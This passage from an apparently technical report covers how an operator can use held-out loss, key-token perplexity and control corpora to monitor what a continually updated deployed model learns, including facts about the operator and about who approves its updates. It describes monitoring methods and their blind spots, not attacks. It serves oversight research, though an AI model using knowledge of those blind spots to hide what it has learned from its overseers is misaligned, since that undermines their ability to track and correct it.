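Their measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. In government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on distant text. Across a range of models, ordinary perplexity on these reports had a correlation of −0.11 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while LongPPL had a correlation of −0.97. A perfect measure would have −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores. On two other benchmarks, the correlations were about 0.3 for ordinary perplexity, which is in the wrong direction, and −0.85 and −0.83 for LongPPL. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that low perplexity can coexist with wrong answers,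 and they agree that LongPPL would not necessarily suffer from this smoothing.

An operator could adapt the method to find fact-bearing tokens. The operator would run the frozen copy of the model on each test document twice, once with the document alone and once with a sheet of relevant facts placed before it. The fact-bearing tokens are those that the sheet makes much easier to predict. The operator would then track the updated model's loss on those tokens, without the sheet.

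Measuring loss only on selected tokens might not work as well here as it does for long documents, because the tokens have to be chosen to suit the question. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL on short reasoning texts, where distant context matters little. It did worse than ordinary perplexity, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

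Key tokens can also be scarce. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), they make up 1.42% of the text, and the number per document ranges from 6 to 7,127. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high. The first paper pools the key tokens from all documents before averaging, which avoids that problem but lets a few documents dominate the result. An operator who pools tokens should still calculate the standard error by document.

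Whatever the method, the operator must fix the list of tokens before scoring the updated model. The 200 tokens in a million that improved most would show a large fall in loss after any update, even one that taught the model nothing. A fixed list covers only the facts somebody thought to include, so the operator still needs the averages by domain to detect gains on other facts.

### Loss compared with accuracy

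Counting a model's right answers to questions tests knowledge more directly than loss does, but it is less sensitive to small gains. If a model's probability for the right answer to a multiple-choice question rises from 5% to 30% while a wrong option stays ahead at 60%, its accuracy on that question remains zero, but its loss on the right answer falls from 3.0 to 1.2 nats.

Heineman and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by scoring 30 benchmarks both with their usual measures, such as accuracy, and with bits per byte on the correct answer. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark under each measure. The signal is the gap between the best and worst of 25 models trained on different text, and the noise is how much one model's score varies between versions saved near the end of its training. Both are relative to the average score.

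| Benchmark | Usual measure | Bits per byte on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| Average score over all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 |

For 90% of the benchmarks, bits per byte also helped the researchers predict from small models which training text would work best for larger ones. It helped less consistently with forecasting the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. The error fell for 73% of benchmarks but rose for some, including SQuAD, a reading test, where it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

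These ratios come from models with about a billion parameters, which can barely do some of the tasks. Their accuracy on school mathematics is mostly noise, so almost any smoother measure would be an improvement. Switching from accuracy to loss would probably help less with a more capable deployed model. The ratios also describe loss on the correct answers, which are mostly fact-bearing tokens. The signal would be weaker in ordinary prose, where other tokens would dilute it.

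Heineman and colleagues also found that a smaller test can be better than a larger one. Sixteen of MMLU's subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full set, and other researchers had found mistakes in the questions for many of the noisiest subjects. An operator who writes questions about its own staff and procedures may therefore do better to use a short, carefully checked set and record both the loss on each right answer and whether the model answered correctly.

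## What makes the loss fall or rise as a model keeps learning

A small fall in held-out loss, even one measured reliably, has at least five possible causes, and only some of them involve new knowledge. These causes differ in how they change the loss across domains and tokens.

| Cause | Where the loss falls | Which tokens improve |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Domains about the subject learned | Names, numbers and other fact-bearing tokens |
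| Familiarity with a genre or format | All text in that style, whatever its subject | Headings, layout and stock phrases |
| Leaked or near-duplicate text | A few individual documents | Nearly all tokens, including ordinary words |
| Better general language skill | Almost every domain, by similar amounts | Mostly ordinary words |
| Better-calibrated confidence | Almost every domain | Tokens the model used to rate as very unlikely; those it expected may get slightly worse |

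The loss usually changes for several reasons at once. For example, a month of user conversations can teach a model some names and the house style of the company's emails, and make its predictions less confident.

### New facts and how quickly they fade

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on news up to September 2017 and tested it on news from 2018 and 2019. They then repeated the test while adjusting the model's weights slightly as it worked through the articles. This barely changed overall perplexity, which fell from 22.45 to 22.17, or 0.013 nats per word. On words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", perplexity fell from 110 to 66, or 0.50 nats. Perplexity nearly halved on the first mention of such a word in an article, where the model could not copy it from earlier in the text, so the model must have learned something from previous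 articles.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts more closely. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. They then resumed training OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its partly trained versions, and inserted the passages into its ordinary training text. Forty of the passages appeared ten times each in identical wording, 100 training steps apart, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, based here on about 4 million tokens. Another 40 appeared ten times each in varied wording, and the last 40 appeared only once.

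After each step, they measured the log-probability of the closing words of three kinds of test sentence:

- **Memorisation:** a sentence copied from the passage.
- **Paraphrase:** the same fact in different words.
- **Composition:** a sentence that follows only from combining several statements in the passage.

The log-probability jumped after each exposure, then fell back until the next one, and the gains built up over repeated exposures. The jump was largest for memorisation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for composition. When the wording varied, the gap between memorisation and paraphrase almost disappeared. Identical wording produced bigger jumps but faster forgetting than varied wording, and both ended up with similar gains.

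The paraphrase result matters most for monitoring, because held-out text shouldn't repeat a training passage word for word. It suggests that learning a fact lowers the loss on new text that states it, though often by less than on the original passage. Chang and colleagues did not test whether OLMo could give the facts in answer to questions.

The gains faded roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo that had met the facts in varied wording, each tenfold increase in steps removed about 23% of the gain on paraphrases. Fading was much faster per token when each step used a sixteenth as much text. Their fitted lines imply the following:

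| Text per training step | Half the gain gone after | All of it gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens | 0.6 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| 0.26 million tokens | 0.07 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |

The 87 billion figure is a long extrapolation, since they followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. Some gains may never disappear. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the Pythia models retained passages from their training data. On average, retention levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, and the smallest retained nothing.

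### How often to score the model

Suppose a deployed model trains in small steps on 100 million tokens of user data a day. If facts fade at the rate in the second row, a fact that appears on a single day will lose half its gain within a day and all of it in 25 days. An operator who scores the model monthly might never notice the gain. These rates come from ordinary pretraining, and reinforcement learning or adapters may behave differently, but they are a good reason to score every update before the next one begins. The operator-related corpus is small enough to score that often. Where scoring every update would take too much compute, the operator can save a copy of every version and score the copies later if something looks wrong.

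Facts that keep coming up are easier for a model to learn. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can eventually recall a fact only if it sees the fact again before the gain from the previous exposure has faded. A department head's name that comes up in conversations every day would meet this condition, but an incident that one user mentioned once probably wouldn't.

Evaluations should also run at a fixed interval after each update. In one experiment, the gain peaked up to 50 steps after each exposure and then began to shrink, so a model may look more knowledgeable immediately after an update than it does a week later.

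### Familiarity with a genre or format

A model can learn a style of writing from very little text. In the 2026 paper *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, five passes over 10,000 examples were enough for small models to predict children's stories, news and Wikipedia articles better than assistants trained on far more text, including SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens. Ten thousand examples contain few facts by comparison, so most of the advantage probably came from familiarity with the style. The comparison may overstate the small models' advantage, because training a model as an assistant tends to raise its loss on ordinary prose.

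The improvement should carry over to any text in the same style. If a model has learned how one laboratory writes its incident reports, it will also get better at predicting similar reports from a laboratory that was not in its training data.

Style can also affect the loss on tokens that carry facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained OLMo 2 1B on documents stating new facts. Its recall of old facts rose slightly at first, although the new documents contained none of them. Training on statements of fact had made the model favour answers over other continuations. After "The capital of France is", for example, a model might initially rank "Paris" above every other city but below "a" or "known", and such training would move "Paris" to the top. A fall in loss on names and numbers is therefore good evidence that a model has learned new facts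 only if the loss hasn't also fallen on names and numbers in comparable text about other subjects.

### Leaked text

On a leaked test document, the loss falls sharply on ordinary words as well as names. The operator should therefore look at the change for each document. If the loss falls by 0.01 nats on most documents and by 1 nat on three, those three may have leaked.

The most direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to compare models that trained on a document with models that didn't. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) does this by training many models on random subsets of the same data. Doing the same for a large deployed model would take far too much compute. The frozen copy needs no extra training and can serve as a rough substitute for a model that never saw the document. It is only rough because the frozen copy also wasn't trained on anything else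 in the updates.

### General skill and confidence

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much better language skill can lower the loss. The team trained models on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time, and tested each version on months it had not yet reached. With 3 billion parameters, doubling the amount of training text lowered the loss on those future months by 0.016 nats for web pages in general, 0.015 for Wikipedia and 0.010 for news. The extra text came from the same past months, so it couldn't have taught the model about later events. The loss fell by similar amounts on quite different kinds of text, as one would expect from better language skill, though better knowledge of older facts probably contributed.

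Confidence can change the loss even if the model learns nothing. Suppose a model has two candidates for the next token, and its favourite is right 70% of the time. If it always gives its favourite a probability of 90%, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76 nats.

If an update lowers the probability the model gives its top token to 70%, the expected loss falls to 0.61 nats, even though the top token is the same every time.

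An operator can remove much of this effect by rescaling confidence before comparing versions. The standard method, temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total so that they again add up to 1. A value of T above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the order of the candidates. In the example, T = 2.6 turns 90% into 70%. The operator finds the T that gives each version its lowest loss on a separate set of texts, then uses it to score that version on the test corpora. This requires the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position. Also, a single T can't correct a model that is overconfident about memos and too cautious about news.

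### Dating a model's knowledge by its perplexity

The closest existing use of perplexity to track what a model has absorbed is a method that estimates how recent its knowledge is. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the perplexity of a range of open models on the opening of every version and looked for the month where it was lowest. A page usually changes little from one month to the next, so its style and difficulty stay nearly constant, and much of the difference in perplexity comes from the edits.

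For Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, loss was lowest on text from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted text from 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were older versions, many of them from web pages collected over the previous years.

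The model FalconRW best predicted Wikipedia pages from around January 2020. Its developers had removed Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but copies on other websites got through. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in the C4 dataset that differed only in their spacing, even though its developers had removed repeated passages.

Another test used 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web data in the Pile ended. This test is less tightly controlled because each month has different articles.

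An operator that has kept old versions of its staff directory or procedures manual could use the same method. At release, a model that has never seen any of them should do about equally well on each month's version, apart from differences due to length and wording, which the operator can measure with the frozen copy. If the updated model later does best on versions written after release, it has probably absorbed recent changes. Cheng and colleagues got consistent results with more than about 50 documents per month, so a fairly small organisation might manage this. The method estimates how recent the model's knowledge is, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows. Cheng and colleagues rescaled each model's perplexities to run from 0 to 1, so a small dip in perplexity can look the same as a large one.

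### Why a frozen model gets worse on newer text

A frozen model's loss on fresh text tends to rise over time because the world changes. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this by comparing models trained only on older text with control models trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The out-of-date models had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher (0.15 nats per word) on a larger news collection. The gap widened with the age of the training data, and larger models went out of date in the same way.

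Predictions of proper nouns and numbers got worse fastest, but common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline because they appear so often. Politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle subjects.

Similar gaps appeared with the bigger models in *TiC-LM*. On text from months they had not yet been trained on, the 3-billion-parameter models with the larger training budget had losses 0.145 to 0.166 nats higher than a model trained on every month, depending on the update method. With the simplest method, the gap was 0.145 nats for general web pages, 0.099 for news and 0.059 for Wikipedia.

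An updated model's lead over the frozen copy on fresh text reflects new slang and page layouts as well as new events. Li, Armandpour and colleagues suspect that formatting changes affect scores over all tokens, which is partly why they scored only the proper nouns in one of their Wikipedia tests. An operator could similarly compare the lead on proper nouns and numbers with the lead on all other words.

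### Rises that do not mean the model has forgotten

Training a model to be a better assistant can raise its loss on text written by people. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Perplexity was higher afterwards on all nine text collections tested, including conversations similar to those used in that training. The tuned models also put more of their probability on a single token, which raises the loss whenever a human writer chooses a different one.

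The rise in perplexity after tuning doesn't show that the models knew less, since tuned models do very well on many tasks. But it was more than a superficial change in confidence, because the tuned models still had higher perplexity after Li, Shi and colleagues trained the tuned and untuned versions further on text from each collection. Temperature scaling would therefore probably remove only part of the rise.

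Loss can also rise because knowledge has become temporarily inaccessible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and its loss on those questions rose sharply.

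To find out whether the knowledge had gone, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100%. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure restored accuracy to 96%. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them in answer to questions. An operator therefore can't treat a rise in loss as proof that a model has lost knowledge.

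Palit and colleagues found that this kind of forgetting can partly reverse without any retraining on the old material. In a small model trained on invented biographies, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Early in training, the model's representations of the old facts all shifted in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift blocked recall but left the differences between the old facts' representations mostly intact. It partly reversed as the model learned the new facts individually. Smaller changes specific to each old fact kept building up and caused the slow decline.

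The pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were arbitrary, such as the randomly assigned employers of invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. But Palit and colleagues could restore most of it by removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix, so the model still had much of that knowledge.

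They measured recall, not loss on ordinary text, but loss could plausibly change in the same way. If it did, an operator comparing June with May might see the loss fall and conclude that the model had learned something new, when it had only regained access to what it knew in April. Comparing every version with the released model avoids this mistake.

The settings used for an update also affect the loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on general web text and then on mathematics, which lowered its loss on mathematics but raised it on the web text. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on text it had generated nearly eliminated the rise.

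In other experiments, models with 6 million parameters learned Spanish after training mainly on English. They forgot more English when the learning rate was higher, which makes each weight update larger, or when they lacked spare capacity. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, while one trained on 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. An operator who lowers the learning rate or adds old text to the training mix may therefore see general-world loss fall just because the updates cause less forgetting. These settings are worth recording next to the scores.

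### Separating the causes

The frozen reference model helps separate changes in the model from changes in the text, but it can't show whether the model has learned new facts or a new style. To tell these apart, the operator also needs a matched control corpus, which is text of the same kind and date about things the updates could not have taught. A laboratory might use memos from a partner laboratory whose staff never use the system and whose documents never reach it.

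Economists call the resulting comparison difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in loss on the test corpus) − (change in loss on the control corpus)

Lesci and colleagues used this method to measure memorisation. They compared changes in a model's predictions on about 14,300 training sequences with changes on 2,000 sequences it had never trained on. Applying the method to text about an operator is a proposal, and the figures below are invented. Each corpus has 300 memos written after release.

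| | Frozen copy (nats) | Updated model (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos about the operator | 2.90 | 2.78 | −0.12 |
| Control memos | 2.95 | 2.87 | −0.08 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.04 |

Two-thirds of the fall also appears in the control memos, so it probably comes from style, general skill or confidence. The operator then rescales the confidence of both versions and scores them again. The falls shrink to 0.09 nats on the memos about the operator and 0.05 on the control memos, which suggests that confidence accounted for 0.03 nats in each corpus. The difference is still 0.04. The operator also finds that two of the memos about the operator had leaked into the training data. Without them, the fall is 0.08 nats and the difference is 0.03, which is the best estimate of what the model has learned about the operator.

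If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across memos, the standard error for each corpus is about 0.006 nats. The standard error of the difference is larger, about 0.008 nats, because both corpora contribute to it. The difference is therefore nearly four standard errors from zero, if the memos are independent.

The method assumes that the loss on both corpora would have changed by the same amount if the model had learned nothing about the operator. Lesci and colleagues call this the parallel trends assumption. It would fail if the two laboratories used different memo templates and users often pasted in only one of the templates. The operator can test the assumption by repeating the comparison on an update whose training data contained nothing about either laboratory. If the assumption holds, the difference should be close to zero.

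A control is harder to find for the general-world corpus, because users might teach the model about almost anything. One option is to write encyclopedia articles and news reports about invented people and places, as Chang and colleagues did, but never train the model on them. Unless the articles leak, the model can't learn those facts, so any fall in loss must have another cause.

The control corpus must also be separate from the updates. If the partner laboratory shares a director with the operator, a model that learns the director's name will improve on both sets of memos. The subtraction will then hide some of the knowledge the operator is trying to detect.

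## Whether a falling loss means the model can use what it has learned

If the loss falls more on memos about the operator than on the control memos, the model has probably learned something about the operator. But it may not be able to answer questions with that knowledge or act on it. In several experiments, models that predicted a text almost perfectly still failed most of the simple questions about it.

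### The perplexity curse

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, call this the perplexity curse. They tested how much Llama-2, an open model from Meta, could learn from new documents. They used Wikipedia articles on subjects from 2023, most of which were too recent to be in its original training data. For the main test, they took the opening sections of 256 articles about films and had another language model write roughly five questions on each, such as who edited *Oppenheimer*.

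The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained on these articles ten times, until its perplexity on them reached one. This is the lowest possible value, and it means the model gave the right token a probability of almost 100% at every position. The model then answered only 27.6% of the questions correctly.

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the articles | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After training on the articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
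| After training on the articles, then instruction tuning | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Original model with the article in view | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Instruction tuning is further training on questions and answers, in this case about other films whose articles were also in the model's training data. The bottom row is a more realistic ceiling than 100%, since scoring requires a near-exact match with the expected answer. Training on the articles closed 29% of the gap between the starting score and that ceiling for the smaller model, and 40% for the larger one. Instruction tuning raised these figures to 33% and 48%.

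Jiang and colleagues also found that, among runs that had all reached a perplexity of one, those with more passes or a higher learning rate typically answered more questions correctly, unless the rate was too high. Models with the same loss can therefore have quite different amounts of usable knowledge.

### From training documents to held-out text

The perplexity of one was measured on articles the model had trained on, so it shows memorisation. Held-out loss is harder to lower by memorising. Suppose an operator's updates include the Wikipedia article on *Oppenheimer*, and the held-out corpus includes a newspaper review of the film. Reciting the article does little to help the model predict the review. The loss on the editor's name in the review falls only if the model has linked the name to the film in a way that doesn't depend on the article's wording, and answering a question requires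 much the same thing. A fall in held-out loss is therefore better evidence of usable knowledge than an equal fall in training loss.

The perplexity curse still matters for monitoring. If a test document leaks into the updates, the loss on that document may drop almost to zero while the model can answer only a minority of questions about it, as Jiang and colleagues found.

The other problem is that a review gives the model more context than a question does. A review has probably named the director, the stars and the subject before it mentions the editor, and the model may need several of these clues to predict the editor's name. The question "Who edited *Oppenheimer*?" contains only the title. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the loss on other texts about the same films, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

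### Facts tied to the words around them

A model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it in the document. The *Oppenheimer* article names the film's editor in a sentence that doesn't mention the film (editing "was handled by Jennifer Lame"). Training on the article makes her name more likely after the text that precedes it there, but not necessarily after the film's title alone.

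In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by moving the opening sentence of each film article to second, third, fourth or fifth place and training a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each version. The copies correctly answered far fewer questions about that sentence when it no longer came first, even though their perplexity on the rearranged articles was about 1.00 in every case.

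The pattern was similar in articles left in their original order. The 7B model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about first sentences, but only 6% to 12% of those about later ones. The 70B model answered 65.3% and 22% to 28%, respectively. Later sentences may state harder facts, so moving the same sentence to different positions is a better test of the effect of position. Doubling the amount of training helped mainly with facts at the beginning.

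Saito and colleagues also scored the moved sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training. The later the sentence had appeared in the training text, the higher its perplexity, which matched the drop in correct answers. So loss revealed the problem once that context was removed. An operator could therefore include short, self-contained statements in the operator-related corpus, such as a one-line notice naming a manager. If the loss falls on names deep inside long memos but not on the same names in short notices, the model probably depends on the surrounding text.

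In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause inside the model. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

With one biography per person, a model could predict the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Making the model larger and training it for up to 1,350 passes didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

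Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always correct even before the text had stated any of the six facts. The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned that someone with a certain birthday and degree works at a certain company, so it could not retrieve the employer from the name alone.

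Variety in the training text therefore matters a lot. If dozens of users mention the same manager in their own words, the model gets the kind of training that made facts usable in this experiment. A procedures manual that users paste in unchanged provides much less variety. Varied wording also helped OLMo predict paraphrases of invented facts in Chang and colleagues' experiment. A fall in loss on freshly worded text is therefore a sign that the model may have learned the fact in a usable form.

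### Facts learned in one direction

Even varied wording may not be enough if the fact always appears in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each paraphrased 30 times. For some facts, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name.

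For facts always stated with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the name after the description, and found it no higher for the correct name than for a random one. If users always write "Imran manages the night shift", the loss on "Imran" in "The manager of the night shift is Imran" may not fall at all. The flat loss would correctly indicate that the model can't answer "Who manages the night shift?" But the model might easily answer "What does Imran do?", so the corpus should include important facts in both orders.

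Newer small models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, scored close to 0% on reversed facts after ordinary training. Training the model to fill in hidden parts of sentences raised accuracy to 45.0% on facts about invented celebrities and 16.7% on statements about nonsense words. Inside the model, though, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model had stored them separately.

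Changes to the training data can also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order in the training data and finds that training on both orders largely removes it.

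That may be why the effect is milder for well-known facts in large models, which have probably seen many of them in both orders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when the order was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder for any of the models. A fact about an operator's staff that reaches the model through a few users is more likely to have appeared in only one order.

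### Applying an updated fact

A model may be able to state a new fact but not use it when a question doesn't mention it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, give the example of a model that can state that H&M has left Russia but still recommends its Moscow shop. To test for this, they invented a development for each of 1,000 real people, companies and institutions, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for one pass over these articles mixed with real news.

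In Li and Goyal's direct test, the models had to pick the new fact out of four options. After ordinary training, and with step-by-step reasoning, Llama chose correctly 41.5% of the time and Mistral 34.5%. Li and Goyal also tried starting each training article with the model's own account of its existing knowledge of the subject. This raised Llama's score to 60.7% and Mistral's to 71.0%.

The indirect test had 60 questions asking for lists, such as which events a company sponsors. The correct list depended on a new fact that both models had already identified in the multiple-choice test. Whatever the training method, the answers reflected the new fact in at most 3% of cases and the old one in 78% to 85%. Even when the models could read the right articles, they used the new fact only 69.6% of the time.

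This is an unusually hard test, because the model has to override something it learned from far more text. A model that learns who approves its updates may have no earlier belief to override. O'Neill and colleagues' models could apply new facts quite well after 24 varied examples of each, so the 3% figure probably underestimates how well a model can use entirely new facts.

Li and Goyal also checked whether perplexity could predict which questions a model would get right. Ordinary training lowered Llama's perplexity on the invented articles from 7.89 to 4.71, about half a nat per token. But the articles behind correct answers had nearly the same perplexity as those behind wrong ones (4.66 and 4.71 in the test that didn't offer the old fact as an option). They conclude that perplexity doesn't show how well a model has memorised an update.

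Their figures are also consistent with a weaker conclusion. Perplexity is slightly lower for correct answers, by up to 0.024 nats, in all twelve such comparisons, which cover two models, three training methods and two versions of the multiple-choice test. The comparisons share articles and models, so they are not twelve independent results. Still, if each answer depends on a few tokens in a long article, one would expect a small difference in this direction. Scoring only the tokens that carry the facts would have been a better test.

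### Low loss on a wrong answer

To prove that low perplexity can coexist with wrong answers, Veličković and colleagues use a task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and it tracks the position of each token in one of the common ways.
- It always outputs the symbol it considers most likely.
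- There is an endless string whose opening stretches it copies correctly at every length, giving each right symbol a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

It follows that, for any margin ε above zero and every sufficiently long length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly even though

loss < −ln(1 − γ) + ε.

If the model is completely certain of the string it copies correctly, γ is zero, and its loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

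The proof changes one bit of the string that the model copies correctly. In a Transformer of this kind, a single symbol has less influence as the input gets longer. In a long enough string, the change barely affects the model's predictions, so the model still outputs the original string and gets one bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but averaging spreads it over the whole string. For example, if the model gives the changed bit a probability of one in a million, the loss on that bit is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over a string of 10,000 bits.

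They checked the result on Gemma 3 4B by asking it to copy strings of 0s, with and without a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

The theorem shows only that such inputs exist, and they may be rare in ordinary text. It is still another reason to track fact-bearing tokens separately.

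### A more accurate model with a higher loss

Perplexity can also mislead when there is only one token to predict, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction a of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 1 − γ. Its expected loss is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

They use this formula to draw iso-perplexity curves, which show the combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same loss. The table shows four cases. The last column gives the loss after temperature scaling, the confidence adjustment described earlier. In this simple setting, temperature scaling makes confidence equal to accuracy.

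| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a much higher loss than the one that is right only 70% of the time. At that confidence, it would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the less accurate model's loss.

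Loss can also fall while accuracy gets worse. Suppose a model is 90% accurate with 60% confidence before an update, and 80% accurate with 80% confidence after it. Its loss falls from 0.55 to 0.50, although it now gets twice as many answers wrong. An operator watching only the loss might think the model had learned something.

Rescaling fixes both problems in this simple setting, because the more accurate model then always has the lower loss.

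To see how often loss and accuracy disagree, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved the model every 100 steps and tested each version. On strings of the lengths used in training, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

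This is a concern for monitoring because text outside a model's task may also differ greatly from its training data. However, Transformers are known to generalize poorly to longer strings on this task, so the result may not be typical of ordinary prose.

### Facts that a model can recall by reasoning

Most of these experiments compare loss with answers a model gives immediately. Deployed systems can often reason before answering, which lets them use more of their stored knowledge. Calderon and colleagues measured this by testing separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it.

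They selected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To test storage, they gave each model the article up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. This is close to what held-out loss measures on a token that states a fact, although the models had probably trained on these articles. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it usually got all four right.

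GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. Requiring the models to pass all four questions makes these failures look more common than they would be in ordinary use.

Less popular facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Reasoning helped more with the obscure facts, adding 20.1 percentage points, than with the popular ones, where it added 11.3. Facts about a laboratory's staff are likely to be more obscure still, so an operator can better test what a system can recall about them by letting it reason before it answers.

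In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. A model that predicts a fact well in context is therefore much more likely to retrieve it by reasoning, even if it fails when asked directly.

### Whether further training makes stored facts usable

Jiang and colleagues' own results also support taking a fall in loss seriously. As the model trained on the articles and its perplexity approached one, its accuracy kept rising. The loss was a poor measure of how many questions the model could answer, but its fall did indicate that the number was rising.

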